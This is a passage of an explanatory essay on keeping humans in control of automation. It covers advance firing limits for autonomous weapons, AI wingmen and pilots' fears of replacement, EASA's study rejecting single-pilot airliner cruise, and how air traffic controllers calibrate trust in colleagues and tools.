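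On this view, people can control a weapon by deciding in advance where, when and against what it may fire. The directive already requires a weapon to finish its attacks within the time and area that its commander intends. If it cannot, it must stop or get an operator's input before continuing. A ship's captain could let a gun fire by itself for ten minutes at objects within five miles, below 500 feet and approaching fast. Setting those limits calmly beforehand may be a better use of the captain's judgement than giving 20 hurried approvals. The limits would also have ruled out firing on Iran Air Flight 655, which was above 12,000 feet and climbing when the captain of the *Vincennes* decided to fire.

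Limits on a weapon work best when they depend on things it can measure reliably, such as height, place and time. A limit such as "fire only at missiles" is much weaker because it relies on the weapon's own classification, and the Patriot system classified a British jet as a missile. Even a limit on place can fail if jamming gives the weapon a false position.

Limits on a weapon also become less safe the longer it operates. A captain who sees no civilian aircraft near the ship can expect that to hold for ten minutes, but a commander who releases a weapon over a town for six hours cannot know who will walk into the area after the first hour. Safety then depends increasingly on a supervisor watching the weapon, who can stop it when conditions change only if they notice in time and the link holds.

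Both sides in Geneva could probably accept limits of this kind for weapons that defend a ship against missiles. The ICRC would restrict such weapons but not ban them all. Weapons that target people are harder to limit in advance, because a soldier trying to surrender may be in the same place at the same time as one still fighting.

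## What pilots say about AI pilots and their own replacement

Most of the people who would supervise AI-piloted aircraft are pilots, and they have heard before that machines would take their jobs. *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (Moscioni, 2025) is by a US Navy pilot who flies the EA-18G, an electronic-warfare jet. He recalls that about 15 years earlier, American students who hoped to fly fighters were told they would be the last generation to do so. In 2009 the Air Force was training more drone operators than fighter and bomber pilots. In 2015 the secretary of the navy said the F-35 would almost certainly be the last crewed fighter his department bought. In March 2025, however, the Air Force announced the F-47, a new crewed fighter.

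The F-47 shows that the Air Force expects to need fighter pilots for decades, though it doesn't show how many. The forecast was about the Navy, so the F-47 does not refute it.

### Two ways to be replaced

Software could take over a pilot's work directly. In DARPA's dogfighting programme, the AI pilots learned mainly from simulated fights against copies of themselves. Serving pilots acted more as opponents and judges than as teachers. The tests did not cover the rest of a fighter pilot's job, such as deciding which targets matter.

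A younger pilot trained with the help of software can also replace a serving pilot. A person still flies the aircraft, but the software does part of the instructor's work. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* discusses what Europe's proposed AI rules would mean for flight schools. For example, the EU's AI Act requires staff to understand AI well enough to work with it. This information helps schools prepare, but it doesn't show how well recruits fly after learning from software.

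A flight school could test whether recruits who train with an AI instructor spot its mistakes sooner or learn to wait for its corrections. It could randomly assign recruits to human instructors alone or to a mix of human and AI instruction, then give everyone the same test flight, with some wrong advice from a machine.

### What military pilots could lose

Moscioni responds to the fear that pilots will lose their jobs by arguing, as his title indicates, that drones will be wingmen and people will keep flying the lead aircraft. But wingmen have traditionally been pilots too. Replacing a formation of four crewed fighters with one crewed fighter and three drones would cost three pilots their places, while adding drones to the four fighters would displace nobody. Moscioni calls the drones "force multipliers", which suggests that he expects something closer to the second case, but the outcome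 will depend on the Air Force's budget.

Pilots have status to lose as well as pay. In The Telegraph's *Fighter pilots used to be gods* (2025), Bagwell, who flew Tornados over Iraq in the 1990s, says that few jobs other than astronaut are as selective. People who worked that hard to qualify may judge AI pilots harshly, though they also know better than most what the job requires.

The division of work that DARPA proposes could cause the loss of skill. As Moscioni describes it, a person may choose the overall strategy, the targets and the weapons, while software handles the details of manoeuvre. Young fighter pilots usually fly as wingmen before they lead, so drones could take the positions in which people learn to judge a manoeuvre. A pilot who starts out as a supervisor might never acquire the skills that Bainbridge worried would fade.

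Pilots may also have to answer for what a machine does. *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out principles for a future airliner with one pilot, who would keep final control but share information and responsibility with the aircraft's software and a ground station. These are design principles without test results, and they could conflict. If the software begins a turn and the pilot has four seconds to object, an inquiry could still find that the pilot had final control and failed to use it. The Army board that recommended a reprimand for the Patriot tactical director took a similar view of his chance to stop a missile.

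The opposing argument is that an air force can send an uncrewed aircraft into defended airspace without risking a crew, which is a strong argument to anyone who would otherwise have to go. Moscioni also expects wingmen to leave pilots with fewer tasks and a better picture of the fight. General Cropsey, however, warns about drowning people in data. Both could be right, since a pilot may make fewer control movements and still have more to watch.

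The remaining concern is that pilots will be left with nothing to do but watch. The best evidence on that comes from airliners.

### The case for one pilot in cruise

Airline pilots already fly alone for short periods. European guidance allows "controlled rest", in which one pilot naps in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes and then waits 20 minutes before taking control again. According to Travel Tomorrow, Airbus and the business-jet maker Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) between 2019 and 2022 to let one pilot fly the cruise alone while the other slept outside the cockpit. Both would be at the controls for take-off and landing. EASA also studied a longer-term proposal to have a single pilot for the whole flight.

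The makers argue that pilots would sleep better in a proper rest area than in a cockpit seat. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* adds the commercial reasons: pilots are in short supply, and some long flights that now need three or four could fly with two. Pilots who flew alone would have to meet higher standards of health and experience.

An industry source says in Aviación al Día's *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023) that an A350 adapted for one pilot in cruise would have extra automatic protection against fire and engine failure, and an autopilot that kept working in more situations. Airbus said that it was not studying flights with one pilot throughout. Airlines were less united than manufacturers. Cathay Pacific had discussed smaller crews with them, while Air France's chief executive said that single-pilot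 flying was not a priority. Industry officials thought that it might start with cargo, because passengers could refuse to fly.

The size of the saving is disputed. If a flight that now carries four pilots could leave with two, the airline would halve its pilot hours on that route. Yet Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in their EASA-commissioned *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, expect no such benefit at present, because they assume that the EU will not relax its limits on crews' working hours for the new arrangement. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the definition in their own annex, which describes flights made longer by letting a minimum crew rest on board. Airlines gain little from paying for the new equipment unless regulators relax the limits, and the saving then comes from employing fewer pilots per flight, which is what the unions fear.

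### What the European study found

Rutten and colleagues asked whether one pilot in cruise could be as safe as two. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a survey of European pilots, and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. The solo period in the experiments lasted 150 minutes, from when one pilot left the cockpit until they were back on duty. The researchers then compared the two arrangements across the events that a crew might face.

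| Event | Two pilots in the cockpit | One pilot in the cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot flying becomes unwell | In one simulation, a colleague noticed after 90 seconds on average | No available sensor system is as good as a colleague |
| The pilot flying makes a mistake | The other pilot can catch it | The pilot must check their own work |
| The cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet | Both are awake | The sleeper may have only 15 seconds to wake and put on a mask |
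| A fault needs both pilots | Both know what has happened so far | The second may be groggy for up to 35 minutes and needs a briefing |
| The pilot flying needs the toilet | The other takes over | The pilot must stay strapped in, although healthy pilots go about every two hours |

Regular visits by cabin crew would only partly solve the first problem. If someone checked on the pilot every 15 minutes and the pilot could fall ill at any moment, the average delay would be seven and a half minutes, five times as long as a colleague took. A cabin crew member might also miss subtle signs such as odd decisions, and many cargo flights carry no cabin crew.

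The simulator experiments support the worry about being left to watch. Pilots who flew alone rated their workload as comfortable or lower and reported boredom throughout. In 80 per cent of crews, pilots reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Automation that flies the aircraft well can therefore leave its supervisor less fit to take over, even before their skills fade.

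Pilots flying alone also made mistakes in judgement. During a medical emergency in the cabin, one pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew found the error only after the second pilot returned. Pilots who expected trouble and called their colleague early had a lower workload than those who waited. The same could hold for a fighter pilot deciding when to ask for help with a wingman, since by the time the need is obvious, the pilot may have no attention left to explain the problem.

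Some results were better for the proposal. Crews dealt with an engine fire about as well after an interrupted solo period as in normal flying. But the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, though for less than three minutes. Few people took part, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of grogginess.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than that one pilot is unsafe. The researchers could not estimate how much several planned systems would help because the manufacturers had not given them details. The companies that want the change are responsible for supplying that evidence.

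### The unions' case and its limits

Pilots' unions welcomed the result. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots across Europe, said the finding "could not be clearer", according to FLYER. In a statement quoted in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, pilots conceded that the study was not final, but called it a reminder that safety must not give way to "commercial convenience". Two years earlier, Tim Perry, who led the Canadian branch of the Air Line Pilots Association, had told regulators that having two pilots on the flight deck was safest, according to AviTrader (2023).

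In a paper for the 2025 assembly of ICAO, the UN's aviation body, the international pilots' federation IFALPA accepted automation as an addition to two pilots but argued that it cannot replace one of them without reducing safety. The federation doubted that anyone could ever reduce the new risks to a tolerable level.

The study found that no existing system could match a second pilot at noticing illness or catching mistakes. This supports the unions about present cockpits, but it does not show that no system ever could. That would have to be tested, and a federation that rules out such a system beforehand goes beyond the study's findings.

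Two-pilot cockpits also do not always have two alert pilots. Many pilots who answered the European survey said they had fallen asleep on duty or seen a colleague do so. Controlled rest leaves one pilot in charge by design. A fair comparison therefore sets planned solo flying, with a rested colleague to call on, against present practice, including its unplanned naps. Rutten and colleagues include controlled rest in their baseline but could not say whether solo periods would leave pilots better rested overall. The gain is probably small, because the 150 minutes include waking up, recovering and a briefing. If recovery takes the full 35 minutes, less than two hours remain for reaching the bunk and sleeping.

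### What regulators have decided

EU rules still require two pilots on airliners. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that EASA had aimed to decide on reduced crews by 2027, but in January 2025 moved the date to 2030. After the study came out that June, EASA said it would focus on a "smart cockpit" for two pilots, which would reduce their workload and monitor whether they were alert and well. EASA would consider using the equipment with smaller crews only if it proved useful in normal flying. Without the agency's support, Airbus's advanced automation project Dragonfly may stay at the research stage for years, according to Dubois in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*.

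Testing the equipment with two pilots would let researchers record whether the monitor or the colleague detected a pilot's drowsiness first. This would test the claim that no machine is as good as a person sitting alongside. But pilots who have someone to talk to may be less bored than those who fly alone, so the test would include fewer of the cases where the monitor matters most.

EASA is also writing rules for AI across aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes a first proposal that covers how to gain assurance that an AI system works, how people interact with it, and ethics. The proposal applies to systems that learn from data and allows controlled experiments where the risk is low. EASA expects the rules to maintain the present level of safety. The first proposal sets general requirements for trustworthy AI, and a second, due in 2026, is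 to connect them to existing aviation law.

At the end of May 2026, the newest entry in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* was about aerodromes, so the second AI proposal was not yet on the public list. The agency invited comments by 12 August on a third issue of its AI Concept Paper. None of this removes the requirement for two pilots, even if an AI system meets every rule on trustworthiness.

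### How air traffic controllers trust each other and their tools

The unions' argument is partly about trust between colleagues, which most studies of trust in machines leave out. For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed controllers at work in two British operations rooms and interviewed controllers about those observations. Controllers work in regular teams, and each adjusts to whoever is at the next position. They say less to an experienced colleague whose style they know, and use shortcuts that get aircraft through faster. They spell out their intentions and stay closer to formal procedure when the colleague is newly qualified.

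Controllers can work safely with a near-stranger because they trust the institution that trained and tested that person. Their trust in tools is also conditional. One tool predicts conflicts from controllers' instructions, so its forecast depends on crews following them. Controllers learn from experience and from each other which cases need a second look, and they compare one tool with another. They are trained never to base a decision on tools alone.

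A squadron whose AI pilot has just been updated is in much the same position as a controller working beside a newly qualified colleague. Its pilots could begin with explicit orders and wide separation, and allow shortcuts only as the new version builds a record. They would also need an institution whose approval they could rely on, because they cannot test the software themselves before each flight. EASA's rules are an attempt to provide such approval for civil aircraft.

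The comparison is limited because a colleague gains experience gradually and can explain a decision in conversation, while an update may change the software's behavior overnight. Procter and Rouncefield's paper is only three pages long, does not give the number of interviews, and does not measure whether controllers' trust matched the accuracy of their tools. The work is part of a project whose partners include NATS, which runs much of Britain's air traffic control and may one day use such software.

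Procter and Rouncefield consider two ways to use AI in a control room. It could recommend actions to a controller, or it could control the traffic while a person on the loop watched and intervened. The second would give people less practice. British controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to stay qualified. If AI did the controlling, managers would have to reserve some hours for people or accept watching as practice, and watching would not exercise the same skills. Air forces could similarly require pilots who direct wingmen to spend a minimum number of hours flying the manoeuvres themselves.

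### Interests, words and behaviour

Everyone in these debates has something to gain. Unions want to protect jobs, manufacturers to sell aircraft, and airlines to pay fewer pilots per flight. Moscioni recommends spending more on uncrewed wingmen and keeping crewed aircraft until the end of the century, which would suit both the drone programme and his own profession. EASA did not start out neutral either. Its *ToR RMT.0739 Issue 1* gave rule-writers the aim of safely enabling one-pilot cruise flying, which makes the agency's later refusal to proceed more convincing.

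Statements against a speaker's interest deserve extra weight because the speaker had a reason not to make them. The head of Air France called single-pilot flying a low priority, even though it could save the airline money on wages. Some pilots admitted to sleeping on duty, which weakened their own side's claim that two people in a cockpit watch over each other. Unlike manufacturers and airline managers, pilots are aboard if the aircraft crashes. This gives them a reason to be right about safety, though it may also make them too cautious about unfamiliar machines.

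People's statements are still an uncertain guide to their behaviour. In the survey about collision-avoidance orders, pilots reported ignoring far fewer orders than radar data suggested. In the European simulator experiments, pilots who had just woken were supposed to wait before joining in, but most participants found this hard to do when something had gone wrong. Several called a fixed wait unrealistic, especially for a captain. They were probably right about how captains behave, but a captain who feels wide awake may still be impaired, because people judge their own grogginess poorly.

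Pilots may trust an AI pilot more or less in flight than they say they do. A pilot who tells an interviewer that they would never trust the software may leave it on during a fight because they have no attention to spare, while one who praises it may disconnect it the first time it turns unexpectedly. An air force could check this by asking pilots before a simulator session what would make them take over, then comparing their answers with when they did.
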